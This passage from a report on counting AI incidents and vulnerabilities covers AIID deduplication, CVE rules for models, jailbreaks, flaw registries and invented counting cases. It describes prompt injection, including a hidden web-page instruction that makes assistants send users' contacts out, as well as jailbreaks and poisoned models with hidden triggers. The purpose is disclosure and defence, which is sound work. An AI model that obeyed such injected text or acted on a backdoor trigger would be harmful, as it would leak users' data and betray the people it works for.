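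Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tried to remove duplicate entries. They first joined entries that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article. They then looked for entries with similar wording, dated within 45 days of each other, and had a language model group them by incident. To merge two entries that human curators had kept apart, they required at least two of three model runs to agree. They told the model to keep entries apart when unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident".

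This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor alone. Mengesha and colleagues reported that the monitor had already listed 9,218 incidents earlier in the year. Duplicates probably explain part of the difference, but Allmendinger and colleagues also dropped entries that described no actual harm or in which AI played no part. Because they merged entries cautiously, the 9,001 probably still include some repeats.

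*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach, grouping an article only if it identifies a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system and either a time or a place. That should keep out many composite narratives. For each article, the software picks the 150 others with the most similar text and the 150 with the most similar facts, such as the cause and outcome. A program trained on AIID and AIAAIC data then judges whether each pair describes the same incident. Because that data reflects the editors' idea of an incident, the program's agreement with their records wouldn't be independent evidence that the boundaries between incidents are right.

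Software could also help the AIID's editors, who were still matching reports to incidents by hand in 2025. Russo and colleagues used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports to test programs that rank existing incidents by their similarity to a new report. Adding the report's full text to its title raised the ranking scores by an average of 15 to 25 percentage points. An editor would still choose from the list, which limits the harm from a bad match. But every report in the tests already belonged to an incident, so the results don't show how well the software would recognise a new event.

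### Counting three blocked ambulances

In another invented example, robotaxis of the same model block ambulances in one city on 3 May and 20 May, and in another city on 8 June. Each time, the car detects the flashing lights but stops where it is instead of pulling over, which delays a patient's treatment.

Four articles cover the 3 May obstruction, including a feature published two weeks later. Two articles cover the 20 May obstruction, and two cover the one on 8 June. On 30 June the company recalls the software, and a ninth article describes the recall, the fault and all three obstructions.

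| Way of counting | Entries | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| By article | 9 | Each article is a separate report |
| By event | 3 | There were three obstructions, and the recall is a response to them |
| By variant group | 1 | One incident has two variants, with the same model, fault and kind of harm |
| By campaign | 0 | Three accidents have no common objective |

Atherton and McGregor explain that a later official notice belongs with the original incident, using a similar case in which a regulator investigates a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance. The recall article would likewise join the existing records. But if the recall notice revealed two more obstructions that nobody had reported, those could be new events.

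The count by variant group depends on when the editor decides. Until 30 June, outsiders wouldn't have known that the obstructions had the same cause, so a careful editor might have created three related incidents. After the recall, there would be a good case for a single incident with two variants. An editor might still count two incidents, keeping a separate record for 8 June, if, for example, the authorities in that city had suspended the company's permit.

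If a hacker had made the cars block the ambulances, the campaign rule could apply, and there might be four records, one for the campaign and three for its parts.

The OECD's monitor might produce five entries: one for each obstruction, one for the late feature and one for the recall. It could produce fewer if the language model wrongly joined the events of 3 May and 20 May, which involve the same car, city and kind of victim.

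An ambulance service would want to count by event, because it had three delayed patients. An engineer looking for faults to fix would care more about the variant group.

### When one company has two names

Totals can also change without any new event. AIID editors fill in an incident's developer, deployer, harmed parties and systems from a shared list of *entities*, which includes companies, people, products, types of system and groups of victims. Suppose they gave each ambulance obstruction its own record, but entered the robotaxi company as "Quillcab" in two records and "Quillcab Inc." in the other. The AIID would then show two incidents on Quillcab's page and one on Quillcab Inc.'s.

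An editor can combine the two entities with a merge tool, which suggests pairs of similar names and accepts pairs that the editor selects. The editor chooses which entity to keep. The software then replaces the other one wherever it appears, removes it from the active list and redirects its old page to the page of the one kept. The merge raises Quillcab's total from two to three, although no new incident has occurred.

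Atherton and McGregor warn that editors can't undo a merge through the ordinary interface. This is probably because the software overwrites the old references. Once all three records name Quillcab, an editor can't tell from the records alone which one used to name Quillcab Inc. An editor could easily work that out for three incidents, but not for hundreds. Undoing a bad merge may require recovering data from the underlying database. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to stop work and preserve the affected records, because creating new entities to repair the damage can make it worse.

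Editors therefore have to check that two similar names refer to the same thing. A company and its product can have almost identical names, as can a parent company and its subsidiary. If Quillcab's parent also made delivery robots, treating the two companies as one would add the robots' incidents to the taxi company's total.

Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date they accessed or exported the data. If a company's total is higher in a later copy, the company may have had more incidents, or an editor may have standardized names.

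## Can a model's behaviour count as a vulnerability?

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) has to decide whether a product has a vulnerability, whereas AIID editors start with something that happened. In ordinary software, someone can usually point to the faulty code. This is harder with a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets by training. The same weights that let the model answer a customer's question may also let someone prompt it to do something its developer forbade.

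### What the CVE rules allow

CVE's definition of a vulnerability covers exploitable weaknesses in a product and also any "set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The second part suits AI better because it mentions behaviour and doesn't require a coding mistake. But the policy has to concern security, and a developer's rule that its chatbot mustn't insult people probably doesn't.

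The current version of the CVE Program's rules, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. Under rule 4.2.3, the type of technology can't be the only basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier, and the examples include artificial intelligence and machine learning. A CNA therefore can't turn down a report just because the problem is in a model. Several other rules affect AI cases, although most of them are recommendations ("should") or options ("may") rather than requirements ("must"):

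- **4.1.1:** If the supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree.
- **4.1.2:** Behaviour that has no security impact should not count. Examples of an impact include giving an attacker more access or making a system less available.
- **4.1.6:** Getting past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not usually count.
- **4.1.8:** A product that someone has modified to make it malicious may count.
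- **4.2.7:** CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists.
- **4.4.3:** A CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier, so that people can discuss the problem.

Rule 4.1.2 probably excludes more AI failures than any other rule. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may do great harm without helping an attacker.

The boundary can move, however, because rule 4.1.13 allows CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities as technology and attitudes change. For example, sending data unencrypted was once normal, but CVE now has records for products that do it. If people come to agree that some "vulnerability-like" problem deserves an identifier, rule 4.4.4 requires the CVE Program to consider changing its guidance.

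### Does rule 4.1.6 cover jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Rule 4.1.6 doesn't mention jailbreaks, so whether it excludes them is a matter of interpretation.

One view compares a model's safeguards to a spam filter. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so one missed message doesn't show that the filter is defective. Safety training and the filters around a model are also imperfect, so on this view a successful jailbreak doesn't show that they are defective either.

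*No CVE, no problem?*, by Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, gives some indirect support for this view. It describes early conclusions of the CVE Program's AI Working Group, which reportedly suggested that prompt injections should generally not receive identifiers if they only get past detection, but can if they cause a familiar security problem, such as exposing personal data. The account is second-hand and concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

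The other reading is that trained refusals are not a detection technique, because a model that declines a request is following its developer's instructions about what to produce. A separate filter that screens prompts for attacks clearly is a detection technique.

Even if rule 4.1.6 covers jailbreaks, it makes exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific faults in how a product implements a technique. *CVE-2026-60086* (2026), a record on the site of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, seems to fit the second exception. PraisonAI, a tool for building AI agents, had a defence against prompt injection that blocked only threats it rated "critical" and let through those it rated "high". This is a fault in one product's code that its developers can correct, which is different from a filter sometimes misclassifying input.

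For most jailbreaks, the answer makes little practical difference. Someone who talks a chatbot into writing abuse hasn't gained access to anything, so rule 4.1.2 would exclude the case anyway. It matters more when a jailbreak leads an agent to do something its operator had forbidden for security reasons. If a CNA couldn't decide such a case, rule 4.4.3 would favour assigning an identifier.

### The case for leaving models out

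NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sets out the view that identifiers belong to the software around a model. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that most proposed CVEs for models describe one of three things:

1. A fault in the application that uses the model, or in the framework, which is the software that loads and runs it.
2. A supply-chain problem, such as weights that someone has tampered with or a poisoned dataset.
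3. A statistical behaviour of the model, such as bias, memorising training data or being easy to mislead with unusual inputs.

NVIDIA would assign CVE identifiers to the application and framework faults, under the name of the software. It would mostly leave supply-chain problems to other tools, such as checks on where a file came from. It doesn't regard statistical behaviours as vulnerabilities, and wants application designers to guard against them.

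NVIDIA proposes two tests for assigning a CVE to a model. The model must have failed at its intended job in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be particular to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks a model's behaviour almost never meets either test. It compares the model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed, where the vulnerability is in the application that passed on the query without checking it.

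NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by asking it many questions. The model is only answering, and the application should limit how many questions a person can ask and how detailed the answers are.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes the first CVE for a problem that a machine-learning model caused, CVE-2019-20634. Someone who collected enough scores from Proofpoint's e-mail security system could train a copycat model. The case fits this argument because the record named a product and the fix, which involved limiting the information that the system gave out, was outside the model. Researchers also found a way past Cylance's AI malware detector. The coordination centre CERT published a note about it, but nobody assigned a CVE identifier.

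The argument's strongest point is that security teams read CVE records to find out what to update or switch off, and "this model can be jailbroken" doesn't help much with that. Extra records also create work. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants described how the growing number of reports was adding to the work of checking vulnerabilities, fixing them and assigning them identifiers.

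However, NVIDIA's tests are stricter than the CVE rules. Its summary of the CVE definition leaves out the half about behaviours and security policies, and no CVE rule requires a vulnerability to be unique to one product. Models can also share a weakness to very different degrees. If a new version obeyed strangers' instructions ten times as often as the old one, a company choosing between them would want to know, even though both were susceptible.

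The database comparison is also weaker for prompt injection. Programmers can reliably keep a user's text separate from a database's commands, but a language model receives its instructions and the user's text in the same stream, which makes them harder for an application's designer to separate.

Not all AI companies use the same criteria as NVIDIA to decide which reports to accept. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined AI vendors' disclosure and bug bounty policies. When policies mentioned attacks such as model extraction and data poisoning, they treated them as eligible more than 80% of the time. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaking, but only three accepted it. One possible reason for the difference is that extraction threatens the vendor's own property, a concern Google raises in its policy. Another is that jailbreaks are so common that paying for each one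 would be expensive.

### The working group's playbook

The CVE Program has been trying to write its own guidance since 2024. According to August minutes from the CVE Program (2024), its AI Working Group grew out of a few extra meetings, and the Board asked for a charter so it could formally vote on the group. By January 2025, the CVE Board (2025) expected a document on the programme's position to guide its messages to CNAs.

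The group planned to review a first draft of an "AI Playbook" on 12 May 2025, along with a proposal to tag AI-related records (CVE Program, 2025). But later CVE Board minutes list 7 July as the expected date for a first draft.

The CVE Board discussed a draft for organisations that release products containing AI on 1 October 2025. The draft covered prompt injection and faults in how software loads model files. The working group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, which is close to NVIDIA's position. Board members wanted clearer guidance on the difference between a vulnerability, a weakness and an exploit, and had not decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

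The programme doesn't appear to have published the playbook since. Its list of significant changes in version 4.2.0 of the rules includes nothing specific to AI, and the July 2026 forum was about using AI to find vulnerabilities. CNAs therefore still have to decide for themselves how the general rules apply to AI.

### Models that run on the company's own servers

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, so it normally decides first whether a flaw in one of them receives an identifier. In its November 2025 assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) says it will generally assign identifiers for vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but will generally not reserve them for server-side issues, which occur in systems running on its own computers. The vulnerability must also be exploitable and important. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model-safety problems, which OpenAI asks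 people to report through separate channels.

Because ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's servers, many security flaws in the service may never get a CVE record, even if they expose data. One practical argument for this is that customers can't patch OpenAI's servers themselves and may have nothing left to do once the company has fixed the problem.

The CVE rules partly support that argument. Under rule 4.2.2.2, a CNA should disclose a vulnerability and assign an identifier if it could cause significant harm or if other people need to act or assess their risk. A minor flaw that OpenAI has already fixed may meet neither condition. It is harder to justify not assigning an identifier to a serious leak, because the potential for significant harm is enough by itself, and customers may need to check what the attacker took. Rule 4.2.3 also bars a CNA from basing that decision solely on the type of technology,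 such as a cloud service. OpenAI can still comply with these rules because the word "generally" allows for exceptions.

CVE can include flaws in hosted services. Rule 5.1.11.1 requires a CNA to add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" if every known affected product exists only as a hosted service. The tag doesn't apply if customers can also run an affected version themselves. But Cattell and colleagues found that CVEs for hosted services were rare. They say such records are hard to use because users usually can't see which version they have, and nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem after a fix.

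If a supplier refuses to assign an identifier to a flaw that a researcher has already made public, rule 4.2.1.2 requires a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must direct another organisation to assign the identifier.

Suppose the chatbot supplier in the invented online shop case ran its software only on its own servers and followed a policy like OpenAI's. The leak might then have no CVE record, at least until someone appealed to a Root. The AIID record would be the same, because the customer's address would still have leaked.

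### Reporting flaws beyond security

Cattell and colleagues argue that AI needs a separate system because many of the bias reports in the news don't fit CVE's definition. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside the intent and scope of a model's design. Intent means what the model is for, and scope means the limits of its intended use, including known problems that the developer doesn't plan to fix.

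Both would appear in an extended *model card*, a document in which a developer describes a model. The developer of an image generator might promise in the card that the model will show people in particular careers at the demographic rates of the United States. If the model then showed almost every engineer as a man, that would be a flaw. The same pictures might not be a flaw if the developer had made no such promise.

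The proposed process has three stages:

1. A user submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the model card.
2. The developer checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the stated intent.
3. If the developer rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data from the developer.

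The panel is partly a response to a statistical problem. People expect a model to make mistakes, so one missed spam message doesn't show that a filter is flawed, but a method that reliably gets spam through would be worth reporting. When a user reports bias, the user may have picked unrepresentative examples, or the developer may wrongly dismiss a real pattern as normal error. Cattell and colleagues also want software to repeat the tests after updates, because a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next.

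The main weakness of this proposal is that developers write the cards, and those that promise more expose themselves to more reports. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's detailed card for Llama 2 with the sparse card for Mistral's model, which other companies were meant to adapt and build into their own systems. They suggest a "common use" clause, which would bring a use within scope once enough people had adopted it, even if the developer never planned for it. They do not set the threshold.

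*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition doesn't depend on a model card. It draws on Cattell and colleagues and on an earlier paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). It is nearly the same as the second half of CVE's definition, except that the policy can cover more than security.

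That small change covers most of what CVE leaves out, and a developer can't avoid reports by writing a vague card. But someone has to decide what the implicit policy is. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that defining a reportable flaw involves choices about what behaviour is acceptable, and that others may disagree with theirs.

Longpre and colleagues also compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four accepted only vulnerabilities, namely Anthropic's, Google's, CERT's and one of OpenAI's two. Their own form, FLARE-AI, accepts every kind of flaw and incident so that people don't have to work out which category applies. It then asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. The form doesn't accept such material, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal, and directs those users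 to the appropriate authorities.

The FLARE-AI form can send one report to several developers and registries, which is useful when a flaw affects many models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement in which coordination centres label reports by model or type of impact, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report about Llama 3.3. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so a registry still has to maintain the public record.

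The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is one registry that can record a model's behaviour as a vulnerability. According to AVID's *Base Classes*, an entry can concern a dataset, a model or a whole system, and the failure can be one of security, ethics or performance. AVID sorts reports by the strength of their evidence. An "issue" rests on one or a few examples, while a "measurement" is quantitative. The AI Incident Database (AIID) uses "issue" in a different sense. Contributors submit evaluations in a set format, and AVID vets them before adding them.

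AVID therefore accepts a much wider range of behaviour than CVE, at least for general-purpose AI. But AVID has paused new vulnerability entries, so for now a newly discovered flaw can enter only as a report.

### Five cases

The table compares how CVE and a broader flaw registry would probably treat five kinds of problem.

| Case | CVE record? | Record in a flaw registry? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe loading of a model file | Yes, for the software that opens the file | Yes |
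| Prompt injection that makes an agent leak data | Usually, for the application, but less likely if it is only a hosted service | Yes, for the application and perhaps the model |
| Jailbreak | Usually not | Yes, if it violates the developer's policy or model card |
| Poisoned weights | Possibly, for the particular file | Yes, for the model or the dataset |
| Biased output | No | Yes, with enough evidence of a pattern |

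Some model files contain program code as well as weights, and some software runs that code when it opens the file. An attacker can use this to take over the computer. Both NVIDIA and Cattell et al. treat this as a fault in the surrounding software. The case is harder to decide if the software's documentation warns users not to open files from strangers. Under rule 4.1.3.4, a CNA may decline to count a default setting as a vulnerability if it is well documented and widely known. But under rule 4.1.3.3, it should count a default that enables direct exploitation, and running a stranger's code seems to qualify.

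Prompt injection is a clearer case for CVE when it makes an agent reveal private data. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page in a European vulnerability database, includes a record for GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's list of tasks and problems. The record lists the affected and fixed versions, so customers know what to install. The case also fits NVIDIA's argument, because the fault is in GitLab's product.

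A flaw registry could also record which model the agent used, since another product built on the same model might behave the same way. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it, but of these details, most reporting forms include only the model's name.

Keller cites seven problems in ChatGPT that might have leaked personal data as examples of cases that typically get no CVE identifier. According to Keller, this is because they concern the system's behaviour rather than a separate, patchable defect. The GitLab record suggests that behavioural problems can sometimes get one, and OpenAI's policy on server-side issues may be the simpler explanation.

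The two approaches differ most on jailbreaks. NVIDIA would say that the model is working as trained and the application failed to catch the prompt, while OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy. For Cattell and colleagues, whether a jailbreak reveals a flaw depends on the card. A language model's card might state that the model can produce hate speech, while the card for a chatbot built on it states that a filter will block hate speech. A jailbreak that got past the filter would then reveal a flaw in the chatbot but not in the model.

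If neither CVE nor a flaw registry records a jailbreak, the public may never hear of it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same prompt might work on other companies' models.

Poisoned weights are the one exception NVIDIA allows. If an attacker slips malicious examples into the training data, the model may behave normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. A CVE record is helpful here because the poisoned model is a specific file that people can identify and stop using. Rule 4.1.8 allows a record for a product that has been modified to be malicious, but doesn't require one. Rule 4.2.18 bars identifiers for vulnerabilities created on purpose for teaching or research, so a poisoned model that researchers built for a demonstration wouldn't qualify.

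A record for the poisoned file might not reach a developer who trained a different model on the same data. AVID can attach a failure to the dataset, which would help that developer find the problem.

Biased output has no realistic chance of being included in CVE unless it also affects security. Suppose a language model ranks job applicants lower when their names suggest they are women. Nobody has gained access to anything, so rule 4.1.2 excludes it, and NVIDIA would class it as a statistical behaviour. Cattell and colleagues would call it a flaw if the model card promised equal treatment. One low ranking would prove little, so the reporter would need a fair sample of applications that differed only in the name. Even then, the independent panel might not recognise a small difference within industry standards.

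AVID could accept the results as a report on ethics. If an employer used the model and turned down a qualified applicant because of her name, AIID editors could also record an incident.

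## When are two AI flaws the same flaw?

After deciding that a model or application is vulnerable, a CNA has to decide how many vulnerabilities to count. A researcher might find that two companies' support chatbots both reveal addresses and issue refunds to strangers. Depending on the cause, this could be anything from one flaw to four. CVE has detailed rules for such cases, which its operators have changed several times since 1999.

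### How CVE counts

The main test is whether two flaws are *independently fixable*, meaning that someone could repair one without repairing the other. Under version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules, a CNA has four main questions to consider:

1. Could the supplier fix each flaw separately? If so, each should have its own identifier (rules 4.1.9 and 4.2.11).
2. Does one flaw occur only because of the other? If so, they share an identifier (4.1.10 and 4.2.15). For example, a number may grow too large for its slot in memory and so cause data to spill into the memory next door.
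3. Do several products contain the same vulnerable code? If so, they must share one identifier. If their programmers made the same mistake in separate code, each product should have its own (4.2.13).
4. Is a product vulnerable because it uses another product's functions or follows its specification? If there is a secure way to do that, each implementation known to be vulnerable must have its own identifier. If there is no secure way, one identifier covers them all (4.2.14).

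In the invented online shop, adding the missing permission check would stop strangers from reading other customers' addresses, but they might still trick the chatbot into issuing a refund. The trick would then need its own fix, so the CNA should assign two identifiers. If the trick only exploited the missing check, one identifier would be enough.

When a CNA is unsure whether to assign one identifier or several, the default depends on what it is unsure about. If it can't tell whether two problems are independently fixable, it should assign one (4.2.12). If it can't tell whether products share vulnerable code, or whether a shared function can be used securely, it should assign several. The rules don't include a reason for the difference. A plausible one is that two flaws in one product normally go to the same supplier, who can sort them out later, while a customer who sees one identifier for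 several products may assume that one update fixes them all.

Some rule numbers have changed, so older commentary may cite different ones. The test of independent fixability was rule 4.1.10 in version 4.0 and is now 4.1.9, but rules 4.2.11 to 4.2.14 have kept their numbers. Rule 4.2.9 still refers to rule 4.1.15, which no longer exists. The relevant guidance is in 4.1.14.

### How the test has changed

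The CVE Program's *CD PROPOSAL* (1999) asked participants to vote on three "content decisions" about splitting and merging entries. The vote affected at least 100 candidate entries, at a time when the programme hoped to have 300 accepted.

Under the proposal, flaws in one program were separate if they needed different changes to the source code. Products that inherited the same code shared an entry, so a flaw in the remote login program rlogin counted once, however many operating systems included it. Programs that did different jobs had separate entries even if a programmer had copied the mistake from one to another, so five commands in the IRIX operating system with the same type of bug needed five entries.

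The proposal also allowed an in-between option, one entry with a numbered sub-entry for each product. This would apply when programmers of similar products had independently made the same mistake, as had happened with four e-mail programs.

By 2005 the approach was quite different. MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005) told analysts to split bugs that were of different types or affected different versions, and to merge the rest. One of its examples is a program with five bugs:

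- two buffer overflows in version 1.0
- one buffer overflow in version 2.0
- one SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands to a database into ordinary input, in version 1.0
- one SQL injection in version 2.0

MITRE counted four vulnerabilities because two of the overflows were of the same type and both in version 1.0. It conceded that an analyst could reasonably have counted anywhere from one to five. Under today's rules the count would probably be five, if the supplier could fix each bug separately.

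Guidance from the CVE Program (2014) also counted two bugs separately if different organisations had reported them, but not if only their severity scores differed. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed separating bugs by whether they could be fixed independently instead of by type.

Changes to the current rules don't apply to identifiers that CNAs have already assigned, so a chart of CVE records over 25 years mixes several ways of counting.

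One advantage of the 2005 test, relevant to AI, is that an outsider can often work out a bug's type and the versions it affects, whereas judging whether two bugs can be fixed independently usually requires some knowledge of the code. According to MITRE's *CVE Content Decisions Overview*, the programme changed its content decisions in early 2001 to depend less on how much information was available. MITRE admitted that this wasn't ideal academically, but it was repeatable, and analysts were less likely to have to split or merge entries later.

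*The CVE program's new rules*, published by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, criticises the definition of "independently fixable" as too vague to be useful. The rules do leave its interpretation to the CNA's judgement. Participants at a CNA workshop in October 2025 also named the counting rules among CVE's most significant problems, but these came last of the seven problems in the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), well behind data quality and funding.

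### One prompt, twelve applications

Suppose a researcher hides an instruction in a web page for any AI assistant reading it to send the user's contacts to an outside address. She tries the attack on twelve products from twelve companies, including a travel planner, a recruitment tool and an e-mail assistant, and it works on all of them. Each company wrote its own software, but all twelve products use the same model.

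The applications are vulnerable because of how they use another product, the model, so rule 4.2.14 applies. The count depends on whether the applications could have used the model securely.

A thirteenth application on the same model might provide good evidence that the other twelve companies could have prevented the leak. If it asks the user to approve every outgoing message and the contacts don't leak, the other companies could have done the same, and each of their twelve products must have its own identifier.

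Now suppose the model's developer built the message-sending tool into its service, and customers cannot switch it off or see what it sends. None of the twelve companies could have prevented the leak while using the model, so the flaw is in the model's service and must have a single identifier.

| What the CNA concludes | Identifiers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a secure use, which all twelve companies missed | 12 | 4.2.14 (1) |
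| The model has no secure use | 1 | 4.2.14 (2) |
| Nobody can tell whether it has a secure use | 12 | 4.2.14 (3) |
| It has a secure use, but five products copied the same faulty open-source code for connecting to it | 8 | 4.2.13 (1) and 4.2.14 (1) |
| It has a secure use, and the five products may or may not share the faulty code | 12 | 4.2.13 (3) and 4.2.14 (1) |

Most real cases of prompt injection would fall between these two extremes. Asking for the user's approval helps, but some users approve everything. An application could defeat this attack by stopping the model from reading web pages, but a travel planner that can't read them isn't much use. And if giving up a feature counted as using it securely, almost any function could be used securely. It seems more sensible to ask whether a company can stop the attack while keeping the feature that the model's developer is selling. The rules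 leave this to the CNA, and two careful CNAs could disagree.

The number of identifiers can depend on where people think the fault lies. NVIDIA's view is that application designers should guard against a model's weaknesses. This implies that the model can normally be used securely, which leads to twelve identifiers. Someone who thinks no application can reliably separate instructions from other text would be more likely to arrive at one.

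The figure of twelve also depends on how many products the researcher tried, because the rule covers each *known* vulnerable implementation. If 300 products use the model, another researcher with more time might add dozens of identifiers without finding anything new about the model.

With twelve records, a company that uses the travel planner could look it up and see which version to install. The records would be less useful to someone about to build a new product on the model, who might never search for travel planners. Rule 4.1.14 partly addresses this by encouraging CNAs to explain how identifiers are related. Each of the twelve records could name the model and refer to the other eleven, but the counting rules don't require it.

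### Where AI strains the test

With ordinary software, a programmer can usually tell from the code whether two flaws need two repairs. A model's developer may instead respond to a flaw by training the model further, which can also change many other behaviours.

If one round of training stops a model from obeying both instructions hidden in images and instructions hidden in calendar invitations, the two behaviours may still have been separate flaws. The test is whether the developer could have fixed one alone, and software updates often fix several unrelated bugs together. But the developer may not know, and an outside researcher has even less evidence. When the answer is unclear, Rule 4.2.12 favours one identifier. If CNAs applied it to every such case, a model might end up with a single record for obeying instructions it should have ignored, and nobody could use that record to check a particular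 repair.

Training may also make a behaviour rarer without eliminating it. If an attack worked 60 times in 100 before an update and 5 times in 100 afterwards, the flaw is still there. When a fix is incomplete, rule 4.2.8 allows a CNA either to keep the old identifier or to assign a new one. A flaw that took three rounds of training to fix could therefore have one identifier or three.

The 2005 rules were firmer on this point. In another of MITRE's examples, a program lets an attacker reach private files by typing "../", and the next version blocks that but not "....//". MITRE counted these as two vulnerabilities because they affected different versions. Rewording a prompt to get past a model's latest training is similar, but a registry that counted every successful rewording separately would soon have too many entries to read.

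Hosted models cause a different problem, because a company can change one without giving it a new version number. CVE rule 5.1.3 partly addresses this by allowing a record to identify an affected product by dates as well as versions, so a CNA could write that a chatbot was vulnerable from 3 March to 9 April.

But if a second researcher gets the same result in June, only the company may know whether the flaw was there all along or came back with an update. CVE's counting rules don't specifically cover a flaw that a supplier fixed and later reintroduced. Cattell and colleagues propose rerunning the tests for old flaws after each update, which would at least provide the evidence for a decision if somebody kept the dated results.

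An attack can also transfer between models that different companies trained separately. If one prompt works on four such models, rule 4.2.13 suggests four identifiers, because the models share no vulnerable code. That is reasonable if each company must fix its own model. It is less helpful to researchers, who want to know that one prompt worked on all four and might suspect a common cause, such as similar training data.

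The answer is less clear when the models are related. Suppose ten companies each train the same freely available model a little further, and all ten versions have the flaw. If weights count as code, the ten versions may share the flawed code and need only one identifier. The CVE Program's 1999 proposal combined such descendants if the affected portion had survived later changes. Someone can check this in a program by comparing the relevant lines, but it may be impossible to say which of a model's billions of weights are the affected portion. The current default would then be ten identifiers.

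### Grouping instead of choosing

Some registries record flaws at two levels, so they don't have to choose between counting one flaw and counting twelve. In AVID, each of the twelve applications could have its own report under one vulnerability entry. That would show how many products somebody had tested and that they shared a problem. AVID would have to end its pause on new vulnerabilities first, unless an existing entry fitted.

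The sub-entries that CVE considered in 1999 and the numbered variants that McGregor and colleagues proposed for the AI Incident Database would both have worked much like this. With two levels, someone still has to decide which reports belong together, but a mistake does less damage. An editor can regroup twelve reports without changing their identifiers, whereas a CNA that merges twelve CVE records has to withdraw eleven of them.

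Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI form should prevent some duplicates, because every developer and registry receives the same text and the researcher doesn't have to decide how many flaws it describes before submitting it. Each registry still has to decide how many flaws to record.

### One React flaw with two identifiers

People in a hurry can create duplicates even when the rules are clear. On 3 December 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in React, a widely used library for building websites. The flaw let strangers run code on a server, and it also affected Next.js, a framework built on React. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the flaw at first had two identifiers, CVE-2025-55182 for React and CVE-2025-66478 for Next.js. Both had the maximum severity score of 10.0.

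GitHub, the CNA responsible for the Next.js identifier, reserved it on 2 December and rejected it about 25 hours later as a duplicate of the React one, according to a copy of the record on GCVE (2025).

Next.js' own advisory, *CVE-2025-66478*, states that the flaw originated in React and describes the second identifier as a way to track the effect on Next.js applications. *Decoding CVE-2025-66478*, from Veracode, another security company, confirms that the faulty code was in React components bundled inside Next.js. The two products therefore shared vulnerable code, for which the rule allows only one identifier.

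Almost ten hours after the second number was rejected, Amazon Web Services published a bulletin with that number in its title, *CVE-2025-66478* (2025), although the text explains that the number is a duplicate. A reader who searched only for the React number could have missed a bulletin like this, and counting the identifiers in the first day's headlines would have given two critical flaws instead of one.

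Still, the motive for the second identifier was reasonable, because a company may know that it runs Next.js without knowing which React components are inside. Similarly, customers of an application that bundles someone else's model would know the application's name but might not know the model's.

The CVE Program has been working on a way to meet this need without extra identifiers. In a pilot that the CVE Board discussed in September 2025, a supplier such as Microsoft could add a statement about its own products to the existing record for a component they contain. The Board noted at another meeting that the record format had no fields for this relationship, so the pilot would have to test new ones. As of January 2026, the pilot's demonstration stage was planned for February, and public data would follow, perhaps in March. The workshop summaries mention worries that this approach could produce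 an unmanageable amount of data and that suppliers' statements could conflict.

If the pilot succeeds, its approach could suit AI well. A flaw in a model could have one record, and the makers of all twelve applications could each add whether their product is affected and what to do about it.

### Calling dibs

Duplicates also arise when several CNAs could assign an identifier to the same flaw. Two research groups may discover it at the same time, or several suppliers may use the same vulnerable library. Under rule 4.2.16, the CNAs should work together, and if they can't agree, the lowest-level organisation that oversees all of them decides who assigns the identifier. A supplier that finds a flaw in someone else's component must give the component's supplier the first chance to assign an identifier, if that supplier is a CNA. CNAs should also ask people who request an identifier whether they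 have already requested one elsewhere.

Overlap can also leave a flaw with no identifier, because each CNA may expect another to assign one. The CVE Board's minutes for November 2025 describe this as a "Spider-Man" effect, after the picture of identical Spider-Men pointing at one another. It often happens when a flaw is already public and attackers may be using it, so a delay can do harm.

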